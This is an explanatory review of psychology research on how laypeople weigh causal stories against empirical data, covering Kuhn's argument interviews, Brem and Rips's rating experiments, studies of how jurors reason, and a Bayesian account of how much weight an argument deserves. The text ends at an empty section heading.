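# Can non-experts judge arguments they cannot verify? How laypeople weigh causal explanations against empirical data

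## What it means to judge an argument without being able to check it

People often have to decide whether a technical claim is true without the training to check the argument for it. A patient might read about a new treatment, or a voter might hear that a policy will or will not slow climate change. Psychologists call anyone without specialist training in the claim's field a non-expert or layperson, so a law professor is a non-expert about vaccines. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ask how non-experts can gain understanding from explanations that they are "ill-equipped to assess". Researchers in artificial intelligence have similarly asked whether a non-expert can pick the right answer after two AI systems have argued for opposite ones.

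### Explanation, evidence and covariation

Kuhn (2001), in *How Do People Know?*, describes a small task that separates two kinds of support for a claim. She and Mark Felton gave eighth graders, community college students and beginning graduate students a pair of arguments and asked which was stronger. Both arguments are for the same claim, that teenagers start smoking because they see advertisements that make smoking look attractive. Someone called Smith backs it with a picture of how this would work: the man in the advertisement is good-looking and neatly dressed, he has a cigarette in his mouth, and a teenager would like to be like him. Someone called Jones backs it with an event: smoking went down after a ban on cigarette advertising on television. (The preference for Smith's kind of argument weakened from the younger participants to the older.)

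Smith's argument is a causal explanation, an account of how or why a cause would produce an effect. It makes the claim understandable, but it does not by itself show that the effect happened or that this cause produced it. Jones offers empirical evidence, which is observations or study results that bear on whether the claim is true. This evidence shows covariation, meaning that the effect is present or stronger when the cause is present, and absent or weaker when it is not. More people smoked when the advertisements were on television than when they were not.

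Jones has not proved the claim either. A tax rise or a health campaign in the same year could also have brought smoking down, and Jones gives no comparison with a place that kept its advertisements. Less obviously, the fall in smoking bears on whether advertising matters, but hardly on whether it matters *because it makes smoking look attractive*, which is what both of them claim. Advertisements might instead work by persuading teenagers that everybody smokes. Only Smith's story addresses how advertising works. Kuhn calls this difference "truth versus understanding". In her view, whether people prefer explanation or evidence matters less than whether they see that an explanation may be false and that evidence may not tell them why something happens.

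Kuhn and Susan Pearsall studied whether children aged four to six could tell a reason why something would happen from evidence that it did. The children looked at a series of pictures of a race in which one runner had fancy running shoes. In the last picture, a runner held a trophy and grinned. When asked how they knew that he had won, the four-year-olds often said that he had fast sneakers, which is a reason he would win, instead of pointing to the trophy as evidence that he did. Six-year-olds still made mistakes but kept the two apart most of the time. Adults have no trouble doing this with a race, but non-experts judging a claim in immunology can't see the evidence themselves and have only someone's report of it.

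### Asking what is true and asking whom to believe

The same holds for Jones's statistic. To check it, a reader would need to find the smoking surveys, learn how the researchers ran them and look at what else changed that year. Hardly anyone does this, and nobody could do it for every claim they meet. Instead, people rely on what philosophers and psychologists call the division of cognitive labour, in which each person knows some things well and depends on others for the rest. In *Informiertes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft*, an article on what schools should learn from the COVID-19 pandemic, Bromme (2022) argues that because of this division, citizens must depend on experts wherever reliable scientific knowledge is at issue.

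General education does not remove laypeople's dependence on experts. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a literature review by Hendriks, Mayweg-Paus and colleagues (2020), traces the difficulty of judging scientific claims to the complexity and uncertainty of scientific knowledge. Fully understanding how the coronavirus spreads, for example, requires virology and epidemiology, which in turn draw on biology and chemistry, and a decision about reopening schools also requires social science. The uncertainty comes from imprecise measurement, gaps in scientific knowledge and disagreement among experts.

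Bromme distinguishes two ways a non-expert can judge a claim. In direct evaluation, the reader asks "What is true?" and tests the claim against their own observations, its logical consistency and what they already know. In indirect evaluation, the reader asks "Whom can I believe?" and judges the people who vouch for the claim. His example is whether mRNA vaccines could have long-term effects on recipients' genes. A reader who evaluates this directly may reason that nobody can rule it out for such a new vaccine. That sounds sensible, but the scientific consensus is that there is no such effect. A reader who evaluates it indirectly can accept the conclusion of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, without knowing what an mRNA vaccine is.

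Most careful readers will do some of both, looking for sources they trust and letting those sources explain the matter. Bromme warns that once readers have followed the explanation, they may feel that their verdict rests on their own understanding. The simpler the explanation, the stronger this feeling becomes, which psychologists call the easiness effect. But these readers have understood only a small part of the subject, and whether that part is sound depends on the surrounding immunology, which they still take on the experts' word.

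According to Bromme, people intuitively prefer to evaluate a claim directly, and they consider its source only when the claim conflicts with what they already believe. This habit is efficient and mostly harmless in daily life, but it becomes a problem when only specialist knowledge can settle the question. It may also give explanations an advantage over data. Readers can compare Smith's explanation with their own memories of being fifteen, but they have seen nothing themselves that they could compare with Jones's statistic, so they have to either trust it or set it aside.

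Indirect evaluation is also difficult. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) notes that an expert may be working from preliminary results or have a commercial interest, and that online readers often have little to go on beyond the text itself. Some evidence suggests that non-experts can do at least part of the task. *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016), an account by the American public radio station WAMC of a study by Bromme and Eva Thomm, reports that students rated how pertinent various kinds of expert were to a set of science texts. Their ratings correlated strongly with the researchers' benchmark for every text, although most of the students said they knew very little about the topics. However, they were university students and probably had a decent grounding in science. Recognising that a question falls within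 immunology is also much easier than deciding which immunologist to believe when two disagree.

Some philosophers would build science education around this skill. *The public understanding of what?* argues that schools should train "competent outsiders" rather than try to bring laypeople's understanding closer to that of insiders. A position paper, *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (2025), keeps the distinction between direct and indirect evaluation, which it calls first-hand and second-hand, and proposes a third kind that concerns the people who receive the information.

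### A standard for judging well

If non-experts cannot check an argument, it is not obvious what judging it well would even mean. Probability theory supplies a usable answer: an argument should move a reader's belief according to how much more likely the reader was to meet it if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The Government of Canada's *Science Shorts 3* defines the strength of scientific evidence in a similar spirit, as the size of the change it makes in scientists' belief in a claim. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. With belief written as odds,

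odds after the argument = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of meeting the argument if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting it if the claim is false.

The following numbers are invented. A reader starts at 50% on the smoking claim, which is odds of 1 to 1. If somebody could tell a plausible causal story for 90% of true claims of this sort and for 60% of false ones, the likelihood ratio for Smith's story is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, so the story alone should move the reader from 50% to 60%. If smoking would fall after the ban in 80% of the cases where the claim is true and in 20% of those where it is false, the ratio for Jones's data is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the data alone should move the reader from 50% to 80%. On these numbers the data deserve much more weight than the story.

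The reader, however, has only Jones's report that smoking fell. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Jones would have reported this whatever the truth, perhaps because Jones campaigns against advertising. The probability of seeing the report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, no higher than the story's.

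| What the reader meets (invented numbers) | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's causal story | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Jones's data, with full trust in the report | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| The same data, 20% chance of the same report whatever the truth | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 70% |
| The same data, 50% chance | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
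| The same data, 80% chance | 96% | 84% | 1.1 | 53% |

So a preference for explanation is not always an error. Kuhn and Modrek, in *Do reasoning limitations undermine discourse?*, count using explanation in place of evidence among the reasoning errors that may damage public argument. They are right about someone who answers "How do you know?" with Smith's story, since that repeats the four-year-old's mistake about the sneakers. But a reader who gives the story more weight than a stranger's statistic is weighing the two correctly if they distrust the stranger enough. An experimenter who records only which argument the reader chose cannot tell this reader from a confused one. The 50% is also a judgment about Jones, not about smoking, so a reader needs indirect evaluation even to know how much weight to give a piece of data.

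The figure of 60% for false claims deserves the same suspicion, because stories are easy to invent. For example, one could say that teenagers distrust whatever adults try to sell them, so cigarette advertisements put them off smoking. That story supports the opposite claim about as well as Smith's story supports the original. When stories are this easy to invent, the ratio for any of them is close to 1. In a field with strict constraints on what could cause what, perhaps only 10% of false claims would have a story that a specialist would accept, and such a story would have a ratio of 9, more than twice that of Jones's data. Non-experts can rarely use this fact, because they cannot distinguish a story that a specialist would accept from one that only sounds as if a specialist would accept it.

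Bayes' rule governs how a reader gets from assumptions to a verdict, but it doesn't test the assumptions themselves. Someone who gives every report a 50% chance of being worthless can apply the rule consistently and still trust reports too little if most of them are honest. To find out whether people judge well, researchers therefore have to look across many claims at how often the verdicts are right (accuracy) and whether people who are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time (calibration).

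### What the usual measures record

Most of the psychological experiments on non-experts record something else. The typical participant reads a short text and fills in rating scales. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), in which 43 undergraduates at German universities read texts about the causes of climate change, contains all four of the usual measures, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

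- **Agreement**: how far the reader agrees with the claim in the text.
- **Credibility**: how credible the reader finds the author.
- **Trust in one's own judgment**: how confident the reader is about deciding, with what they know now, whether the claim is correct.
- **Desire to consult an expert**: how much the reader wants to find a competent and credible specialist and rely on that person's verdict.

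The students also rated whether they wanted to gather more information and then decide for themselves. A reader can want more information without intending to defer to anyone.

None of the four measures accuracy. Whether an agreement rating of 6 is a good answer depends on whether the claim is true, which the rating doesn't show. In many of the experiments, the ratings could not be compared with the truth, because earlier researchers in this line had invented their scientific claims so that no participant would have prior knowledge of them. The climate study used real claims, but all the students whose answers were analysed firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. The texts that matched this belief attributed climate change to methane emissions and forest clearing, and the texts that contradicted it attributed climate change to the sun's activity and the earth's orbit.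 The better-supported claims were therefore also the ones that fit what the students already believed. When the students agreed more with those claims, they may have been recognising the better support or siding with their prior belief. This was not a flaw in a study of how prior beliefs and easy texts interact, but it means the ratings cannot be used as a test of judgment.

Credibility ratings have the same limit. Hendriks and colleagues built an inventory in 2015 in which readers rate an expert between pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "competent" and "incompetent", and the answers fall into three groups: expertise, integrity and benevolence. To develop it, they had 237 people read a blog post by a made-up scientist about a made-up drug for improving mental performance. The ratings show what readers ascribe to an author from little information, but because this author was invented,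 nobody can compare them with his actual trustworthiness. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a recent experiment with two replications, likewise records trust in a scientist and belief in the scientist's claim after somebody else has disagreed.

Trust in one's own judgment comes closest to meeting the standard because it is a kind of confidence, but researchers can't tell whether it is too high or too low without also scoring whether people's verdicts are right. The desire to consult an expert is harder to interpret. Wanting help is sensible for readers who would otherwise get the answer wrong, provided they would pick a reliable expert, but the consultation may be a waste of time for readers who already have it right. The rating is still useful because it shows whether people notice that they depend on others.

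Measuring accuracy requires a different design, in which the experimenter knows the correct answers and varies them. In the first experiment of *More than true or false*, participants judged 56 claims on 14 disputed issues, with true and false claims on both sides of each issue. One true claim in favour of biofuels was that replacing fossil fuels with biomass can reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and one false claim in favour was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. A participant who approved of every claim on their own side would misjudge half the claims on that side, and this would show up in their error rate. Experimenters who have non-experts judge debates between AI systems also count correct answers, so those scores should not be compared directly with psychologists' ratings of agreement.

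## Interview studies: how ordinary people and jurors justify what they believe

Rating scales measure how much a reader agrees with an argument, but not what the reader would count as a reason. Kuhn studied this by asking people what causes a familiar social problem and then kept asking how they knew. Her interviews, published as *The Skills of Argument* (1991), are the main basis for the claim that people often tell a causal story when asked for evidence.

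### Kuhn's interviews

In *Science as Argument*, Kuhn (1993) briefly describes interviewing 160 people about why prisoners return to crime, why children fail in school and what causes unemployment. They were ninth graders and adults in their twenties, forties and sixties. The adults included people who had been to college and people who had not, and Kuhn divided the ninth graders by whether they were likely to go.

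Baron's (1992) review of Deanna Kuhn's *The Skills of Argument* lists the questions Kuhn asked. After each person named a cause, Kuhn asked how they knew it was the cause, what evidence they would give to convince someone else, what a person who disagreed might say, and what fact would prove them wrong. She asked most of these questions more than once in different words, so mishearing one did little harm.

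Kuhn counted an answer as genuine evidence if it was distinct from the theory and bore on whether the theory was correct. This is a low standard, because the evidence did not have to be convincing and could even be hypothetical. For example, someone who blames school failure on parents who take no interest gives genuine evidence by proposing to compare the children of involved and uninvolved parents. About half of the genuine evidence was covariation of this kind, and the rest included analogies and arguments against rival causes.

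Kuhn used the term pseudoevidence for a plausible causal story offered as if it were proof, as when someone only describes how a bored parent stops asking about homework and the child gives up. One participant thought that prisoners reoffend because prison gives them attention and care. When Kuhn asked for evidence, she said that prisoners have food and a bed, whereas outside they cannot find work and people are afraid of them, so they commit another crime to get back to their cell. When Kuhn pressed her for particular facts, she added that prisoners make friends inside and have to start again when they leave. All of this might be true, but she was repeating her theory at greater length, without giving any facts that would have been different if the theory were false.

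On school failure, 66% of the college-educated participants and 29% of the others gave genuine evidence, although they said they knew the topic well. An average of about 40% gave genuine evidence across the three topics. Barchfeld and Sodian (2009) report in *Differentiating Theories from Evidence* that only 16% did so consistently. If 40% succeeded on each topic and success on one were unrelated to success on the others, only about 6% would succeed on all three, so the same people tended to do well each time. College courses probably did not cause the gap between the education groups, because it already existed among the ninth graders.

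Participants did somewhat better at imagining a rival theory (about 60%) and at saying what could count against their own (about 50%), but only 25% could answer a rival theory in a way that also defended their own. One participant objected, "If I knew the evidence that I'm wrong, I wouldn't say what I'm saying." The reply is reasonable, but the participant had misunderstood the question. Kuhn was asking what such evidence would look like, which a person can know without believing it exists.

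Baron reports that most participants thought their evidence proved their theory, and that those with poor evidence were as sure as those with good evidence. At the end, Kuhn showed them a report on 25 prisoners or pupils, with no comparison group, in which three experts each blamed a different cause. Most people said it supported their own view. The five philosophy graduate students she also interviewed were the only group in which everyone saw that the report was useless, though Baron wonders what they would have said about useful evidence.

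### Missing facts or missing understanding

People may have told stories in these interviews only because they had no data to offer. Few people know the statistics on reoffending, and some may have taken "What evidence would you give?" to mean evidence they already had. Brem and Rips (1995) tested this in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* with 20 participants who had all completed at least two years of college. Each participant wrote down an opinion on each of 16 issues, such as why teenagers abuse drugs, and then supported it. Ten were asked for evidence in Kuhn's wording, while the other ten were asked to describe the ideal evidence, imagining that they had access to any information or technique they needed.

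With Kuhn's wording, 34.8% of the answers were genuine evidence, and with the ideal wording 57.6% were. These percentages leave out every answer that was neither genuine evidence nor a story. The full counts show a second change:

| Kind of answer | Evidence they would give | Ideal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence | 46 | 68 |
| Causal story | 86 | 50 |
| Would consult experts, journals or newspapers | 6 | 35 |
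| No answer, or nothing relevant | 22 | 8 |

A lack of understanding and a lack of facts each seem to explain part of Kuhn's result. The change of wording made a difference, which it should not have done if a lack of understanding explained everything. But participants still told stories when they could invent whatever facts they liked, and the stories should have almost disappeared if a lack of facts explained everything. Participants were also as satisfied with their stories under the ideal wording as under Kuhn's. They rated the strength of the most common kind, a general account of how the cause might work, at 3.79 and 3.81 out of 7. Someone who tells a story only because they have nothing better should presumably think less of it when they can imagine better evidence.

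The number of answers that proposed consulting an authority rose more steeply than the number that gave genuine evidence. Brem and Rips set the authority answers aside because the participants did not say what they would look for, which is reasonable in a study of evidence. But asking someone who knows is often the best way for a non-expert to handle a technical question, and a scoring scheme that counts only direct evaluation gives no credit for it. When all the answers are counted, the share of genuine evidence rises from 29% to 42%, a smaller gain than when the authority answers are excluded.

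The experiment was tiny, and besides removing a constraint, the ideal wording may have shown some participants what kind of answer the experimenters wanted, because the word "techniques" suggests a scientific study. Barchfeld and Sodian cite two later studies with different results. When Brem and Rips asked participants for the strongest evidence imaginable, 68% gave genuine evidence. But when Barchfeld interviewed 151 people aged 22, only half gave arguments based on empirical evidence, even after a series of very specific prompts.

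Kuhn's own data also count against the innocent explanation that people simply lacked the facts. She interviewed five parole officers and five teachers, who should have had facts about reoffending and school failure. The parole officers reasoned no better about crime than about the other topics, and the teachers reasoned no better about school. Ten people are too few to settle much, but people with experience of a subject evidently don't always use it as evidence.

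Whatever understanding these adults may lack, they can tell evidence from explanation in a simple case. In *Developmental origins of scientific thinking*, Kuhn and Pearsall (2000) gave adults the picture task in which four-year-olds said that a runner had won because he had fast sneakers, and the adults made no errors. Another set of pictures showed a boy climbing a tree and then on the ground holding his knee. When asked how they knew that he had fallen, children often gave a cause instead of evidence, saying that he had not been holding on carefully. Kuhn and Pearsall then asked, "How can you be sure this is what happened?" Even after this hint, the four-year-olds pointed to evidence on fewer than a third of the items.

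The adults in Kuhn's interviews faced a different task from the four-year-olds, so they had not simply failed to outgrow the children's confusion. The children's pictures show the evidence, and the question is about a single event. A theory of school failure is about children in general, and the person has to think of a comparison that nobody has shown them. Four-year-olds also do well when there is only one obvious reason to give, such as that an animal is a zebra because it has stripes. Both children and adults seem to make mistakes when a good story is readily available and the evidence takes more work to find.

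Some adults may also have understood the question and thought that a mechanism answered it. Baron partly defends them. He argues that if someone claims electromagnetic fields cause cancer, it matters whether living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. Without such particles, he would attribute even a statistical association to some other cause. Kuhn replies in effect that plausible theories have often turned out false, and that doctors have found treatments that work without knowing how. Both are right about their own examples. Physics rules out most ways a magnetic field could affect a cell, so finding a plausible one is informative, but almost nothing rules out an explanation of why a child fails in school. Kuhn's strict scoring is therefore reasonable for the topics she chose and less so for technical ones.

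### Recognising a strong argument

People who give a weak justification may still recognise a strong one. Producing an argument takes knowledge and fluent speech, and many people can pick out a good essay without being able to write one. An interview like Kuhn's cannot test this, because the participants hear no arguments except their own.

Barchfeld and Sodian asked 170 Germans aged about 15 or 22 to judge ready-made arguments. For each of six social problems, they read four arguments for the same cause. On teenage smoking, for example, the supposed cause was that babies become addicted to their parents' smoke. The weakest argument was a bare assertion of the theory. The next described one boy with chain-smoking parents who took up smoking at ten. A better one compared teenagers from smoking and non-smoking homes, and the best also addressed the rival theory that friends are responsible.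 Participants graded each argument from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), picked the best and explained their choice.

| Group | Average grade for the weakest arguments | Average grade for the best arguments | Chose well | Explained well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 15, vocational school | 2.98 | 3.22 | 9% | 16% |
| Age 15, academic school | 3.34 | 2.91 | 37% | 19% |
| Age 22, mostly employed | 3.78 | 2.99 | 59% | 35% |
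| Age 22, at university | 4.59 | 2.68 | 82% | 68% |

"Chose well" means picking one of the two better arguments for at least three problems and the weakest for no more than one. "Explained well" means referring to the evidence in at least three explanations. In three of the four groups more people could choose a good argument than could explain the choice, as one would expect if recognition comes first. (The exception, the vocational pupils, did badly on both.)

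But someone who picked at random among the four arguments would have met the standard for choosing well about 44% of the time. The employed 22-year-olds did only a little better than that, and both groups of 15-year-olds did worse, so many of them preferred the weaker arguments. The vocational pupils gave the weakest arguments slightly better grades than the best ones. The texts were long for readers of that age, as Barchfeld and Sodian acknowledge, and the better arguments were more complicated, so some pupils may have marked down what they found hard to follow.

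Eighth graders do better when the task is simpler. In a study by Glassner, Weinstock and Neuman that Barchfeld and Sodian describe, most pupils who had to prove a claim, such as that there is life on other planets, offered an explanation. But when the experimenters gave them one explanation and one piece of evidence, and told them whether to prove or explain the claim, the pupils rated the evidence as more useful for proving and the explanation as more useful for explaining. In Brem and Rips's later experiments, too, students' ratings of evidence depended on whether they saw the arguments singly or side by side.

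Adults can still choose a weak argument from a short list. Kuhn and Modrek asked people in a railway waiting room how best to argue against a doctor who blamed tanning salons for high cancer rates in cities. One option said that many people outside the city visit tanning salons and do not get cancer. Another said only that air pollution was a more likely cause. Over three such questions, 56% of the adults with a consistent preference favoured the option that only named another cause. They may have assumed that it had evidence behind it, since the question called each option a piece of evidence. Judging people by their weak justifications in interviews therefore overstates how many cannot recognise a strong argument, but a good many people both give weak justifications and fail to recognise strong arguments.

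### How jurors build a verdict

Jurors in a trial all hear the same testimony, so missing facts can't excuse weak justifications. Stories are also more legitimate in a trial. Kuhn objects to stories offered in support of a general claim, but she accepts that whether a cause *could* have produced a particular past event is relevant to deciding what caused it. A juror deciding why one man shot another needs some account of what happened that night.

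In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model, in which jurors arrange the testimony into a narrative and then choose the verdict that fits it. According to Brem and Rips's summary, building the story helps jurors see which evidence matters and find holes in their own interpretation. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (2013) describes a later account in which people unconsciously change how they see the evidence while they put together a coherent picture. The danger is that a juror might come to think a witness reliable because the testimony fits the story, and then feel surer of the story because a reliable witness supports it, so that the same testimony counts twice.

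In *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994), Kuhn, Michael Weinstock and Flaton found that people differ widely in how they use stories. Jurors at one end of the range satisfice, meaning they settle for the first account that seems good enough. They build a single story from selected evidence, ignore testimony that doesn't fit it and consider no alternative. Jurors at the other end construct several stories, each leading to a different verdict, and choose the one with the most evidence for it and the least against it.

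Kuhn quotes one juror from near each end, both talking about a man who had shot his father. The first said that the defendant fetched the gun while his father was at the store and shot him when the fight started again. She concluded that he meant to kill his father because he fired four times. The second considered why the defendant had moved the family's pets downstairs beforehand. This could suggest he had planned the killing, but she thought he might have wanted to protect the animals from whatever happened. She also noticed that witnesses disagreed about whether the father had been holding a gun.

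Jurors who settled for one story were very certain and tended towards extreme verdicts. The choices in these trials ranged from first-degree murder through second-degree murder and manslaughter to self-defence. The more careful jurors took more of the evidence into account, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they judged better, because there was no correct verdict to compare their choices with. If the killing was self-defence, a juror could have reached the right verdict after half the testimony while a more careful juror wrongly chose manslaughter.

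Researchers who study verdicts rather than interviews are often more optimistic. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, argues that juries generally weigh the evidence well and apply the law properly. An encyclopedia entry, *Jury*, reports that judge and jury agreed in 74% of a sample of criminal trials. In most of the others, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. Agreement with a judge doesn't show that a verdict is accurate, since judges also make mistakes and two parties who both convict most defendants will often agree by chance. But it does check the outcome, which interviews don't, and it concerns whole juries rather than single jurors.

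### What jurors think knowledge is

Jurors' reasoning habits seem fairly stable, since Weinstock found that individuals reasoned in similar ways about two unrelated trials. To explain why jurors differ from one another, he and Cronin studied 180 prospective jurors for *The everyday production of knowledge* (2003). The jurors justified their verdicts and also read two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war between North and South Livia. Interviewers asked them whether both accounts could be right and whether anyone could ever be certain.

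The answers fell into three broad types. Absolutists thought the facts would settle which account was true. Multiplists treated the accounts as opinions, each as good as the other. Evaluativists thought neither historian could be certain but one might have the better argument. People's answers about Livia predicted how well they reasoned as jurors and how certain they were of their verdicts, while education, age and gender did not. In Weinstock's earlier work, people who thought certainty about the Livian war was possible were also the most likely to be highly certain about the verdict.

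That fits Kuhn's view that people weigh evidence only if they see a point in doing so. An absolutist expects the facts alone to settle a question, and a multiplist thinks no opinion can be better than another, so neither has much reason to compare arguments. However, the researchers scored both tasks from what people said in interviews, and someone who talks fluently about historians is likely to talk fluently about witnesses. Barchfeld and Sodian note that the link does not depend on IQ, but that both tasks demand considerable verbal skill. Nobody changed the participants' views about knowledge to see whether their reasoning changed too.

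### Whether deliberation helps

Real jurors decide together, and discussion might raise alternatives that a single juror misses. McCoy, Nunez and Dammeyer (1999), in *The Effect of Jury Deliberations on Jurors' Reasoning Skills*, showed 104 college students a videotaped murder trial. Some justified their verdicts before deliberating in mock juries of twelve, and others afterwards. Those who deliberated first reasoned slightly better on some of Kuhn's measures, but still far from well.

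Flaton found no such gain in her doctoral research. She interviewed real jurors who were waiting for a trial, before and after they deliberated, and also asked them about a second trial that they had not discussed. The discussion led 38% of them to change their verdict. Yet the jurors justified their verdicts no better after the discussion than before it, even if they had changed their minds, and no better than their verdicts in the trial they hadn't discussed.

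Kuhn thinks the students were repeating points from the discussion because the interviewers prompted them for more, and because they were earning course credit and felt they should. Flaton's jurors heard the same kinds of prompt and could also have repeated points, so of these reasons, only course credit distinguishes the two cases. A small effect that appears in one study but not another may need no special explanation. Flaton's design still suits the question better, because she followed the same people, while McCoy and colleagues compared different people.

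To see how jurors change each other's minds, Warren, Kuhn and Weinstock (2010), in *How do jurors argue with one another?*, paired each of 70 jurors in Brooklyn with another who had chosen a different verdict. In 26 of the 35 pairs, one person won the other over. One pair compromised, and eight were still deadlocked after half an hour. Jurors added to what their partner had said (8.8% of remarks) more often than they challenged it (6.3%), and they rarely mentioned the legal definitions of the verdicts (1.6%).

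The jurors who persuaded their partners spent 11.1% of their remarks on the evidence, compared with 6.0% for everyone else. When only one partner cited the legal definitions and the pair reached a verdict, that partner prevailed in 11 of 12 cases. These results are more encouraging than Kuhn's interviews, because they suggest that people who seldom volunteer evidence may still respond to it. But the winners may have had more evidence on their side to cite, and the experiment measured only persuasion, since there was no correct verdict to show whether the right person had won. Jurors with the more sophisticated view of knowledge talked more and challenged their partners more often, but they were no more likely to persuade them.

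## Experiments that set an explanation against data

Jurors and interviewees have to justify themselves with whatever they can remember or invent. An experimenter can instead write two arguments for the same claim, one giving a causal story and the other giving data, and see which readers favour. The results are more evenly split than Kuhn implied in 2001 when she wrote that explanation "appears to be the clear victor", although she also named several exceptions.

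Some experimenters asked readers how strong an argument was, and others asked how much readers believed the claim afterwards. Neither question measures accuracy, and the answers can differ because readers sometimes call an argument strong but still doubt its conclusion.

### Rating arguments alone and side by side

Brem and Rips had found that people told stories even when they could imagine any evidence they liked. They then tested whether people would recognise good evidence that somebody else had produced. For each of the same 16 issues, they chose an opinion and wrote eight arguments for it. Two were causal stories, one general and one about a particular case, such as a mother who gave up teaching because neither her pupils nor their parents cared. Another only argued against rival causes, which Brem and Rips call discounting.

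The other five each reported observations. In the simplest ones, the cause and the effect occurred together, in one case or several. In better ones, the effect was also absent where the cause was absent, again in one case or several. The best was a field study with an authoritative source, random assignment and statistically significant results.

In their second experiment, 24 undergraduates at Northwestern University saw one argument per issue, each on its own page, and rated its strength on a scale up to 7. The stories averaged 4.13 and the genuine evidence 3.86. The difference was only marginally significant: a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten if students had no preference. In the third experiment, 20 undergraduates saw all eight arguments for an issue on one page and were encouraged to compare them before rating. This time the evidence scored higher, averaging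 3.72 to the stories' 3.12, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Kind of support | One argument per issue | All eight together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story in general terms | 4.09 | 3.24 | −0.85 |
| Story about a particular case | 4.25 | 2.96 | −1.29 |
| Argument against rival causes | 2.58 | 2.66 | +0.08 |
| Cause and effect together, one case | 3.65 | 3.44 | −0.21 |
| Cause and effect together, several cases | 4.00 | 3.51 | −0.49 |
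| Covariation, one case | 4.00 | 3.90 | −0.10 |
| Covariation, several cases | 4.23 | 4.11 | −0.12 |
| Field study | 4.35 | 4.66 | +0.31 |

Most of the reversal came from the stories, which lost about a point, while most of the evidence lost much less. Students who saw the arguments singly rated a randomised study and a story about one case almost equally. When they saw them together, the study led by 1.7 points. They also gave more credit for a proper comparison: with several cases, the advantage of covariation over mere co-occurrence grew from 0.23 to 0.60. (These are differences between two small groups of students, so the smaller ones mean little.)

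The low ratings for discounting lower the average for evidence in both experiments. Kuhn counts discounting as genuine evidence, but Brem and Rips point out that, like a story, it doesn't show that the proposed cause occurs. Proving that neither laziness nor poor teaching makes children fail does not show that uninterested parents do, unless there are no other possible causes. The students' low ratings were therefore reasonable. Without discounting, the averages are 4.13 for stories and 4.04 for evidence when students saw one argument at a time, and 3.12 and 3.92 when they saw all eight. So the students who saw one argument at a time failed to distinguish stories from evidence, rather than preferring stories, and that weakness is probably easier to correct.

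Brem and Rips suggest that people who read a single argument seldom think of a better one. It is easier to notice that the story of the disillusioned teacher covers only one teacher when it appears next to a study of many. Brem and Rips also cite research suggesting that comparing two things draws attention to how they differ. However, in their third experiment they not only showed students the arguments together but also told them to compare them. Seeing eight arguments for the same opinion on one page also makes it fairly obvious that the experimenter expects some to be better than others. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal.

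The samples were small, and all the students came from one selective university. If the eight kinds of argument were spread evenly over the 16 issues, each student in the second experiment rated only two arguments of each kind, excluding filler items, so each student's average for stories rests on four ratings. In the third experiment, each student rated 128 arguments, including 32 stories. This makes the averages steadier, but the task must have been tedious, and few people outside a laboratory read eight arguments for one opinion.

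The same two researchers published a fuller paper in 2000, *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument*. According to Kuhn, it also showed that the preference for explanation depends on context, and its highly able undergraduates preferred evidence. *Reasoning Dialogues*, an article about how people evaluate arguments in conversation, concludes that people judge the strength of evidence or an explanation differently depending on the argument's setting. Like the students in the second experiment, someone reading a leaflet or a news story usually sees only one argument, with no better one for comparison.

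### Choosing the stronger of two arguments

In a 2000 conference paper, Kuhn and Felton presented two arguments about cigarette advertising side by side, Smith's explanation and Jones's evidence. Seeing both did not eliminate the preference for explanation, which weakened only gradually from the eighth graders to the graduate students and also depended on how strong the evidence was. Kuhn gives no percentages for the choices, which she considers less important than the reasons for them.

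Participants had to name the strengths and weaknesses of both arguments, including a weakness of the one they had chosen. Kuhn counted only points about the form of the argument, which would apply to any story or any data. All four of the following points were therefore open to everyone:

| Point about the form of the argument | Typical wording | Share who made it, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
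| An explanation makes sense of the claim | "It gives a reason" | 30% to 60% |
| Evidence reports something real | "It's something that really happened" | 11% to 76% |
| An explanation may be false | "It's only a theory" | 0% to 26% |
| Evidence may not explain | "It doesn't say why" | 2% to 10% |

According to *Inference and claim*, Education for Thinking's page for teachers about the same study, fewer than half of the participants overall could name these strengths and weaknesses. The rest most often talked about whether the claim was correct, for example by saying that an argument was good because it was true. People who judge arguments this way can't learn from them, because they approve only of arguments for what they already believe.

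In the best group, barely a quarter said that an explanation might be false, but some participants may have thought this too obvious to mention. Brem and Rips's students rated stories lower in a side-by-side comparison without having to say why, and Barchfeld and Sodian's participants were mostly better at choosing a good argument than at explaining their choice. The percentages therefore probably underestimate how many people can tell that a story is weak support.

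The last row shows that hardly anyone said data may leave the reason open, even among participants who liked data. Some of those participants may have taken Jones's statistic as support for the whole claim, including the part about making smoking look attractive.

### Changing readers' beliefs

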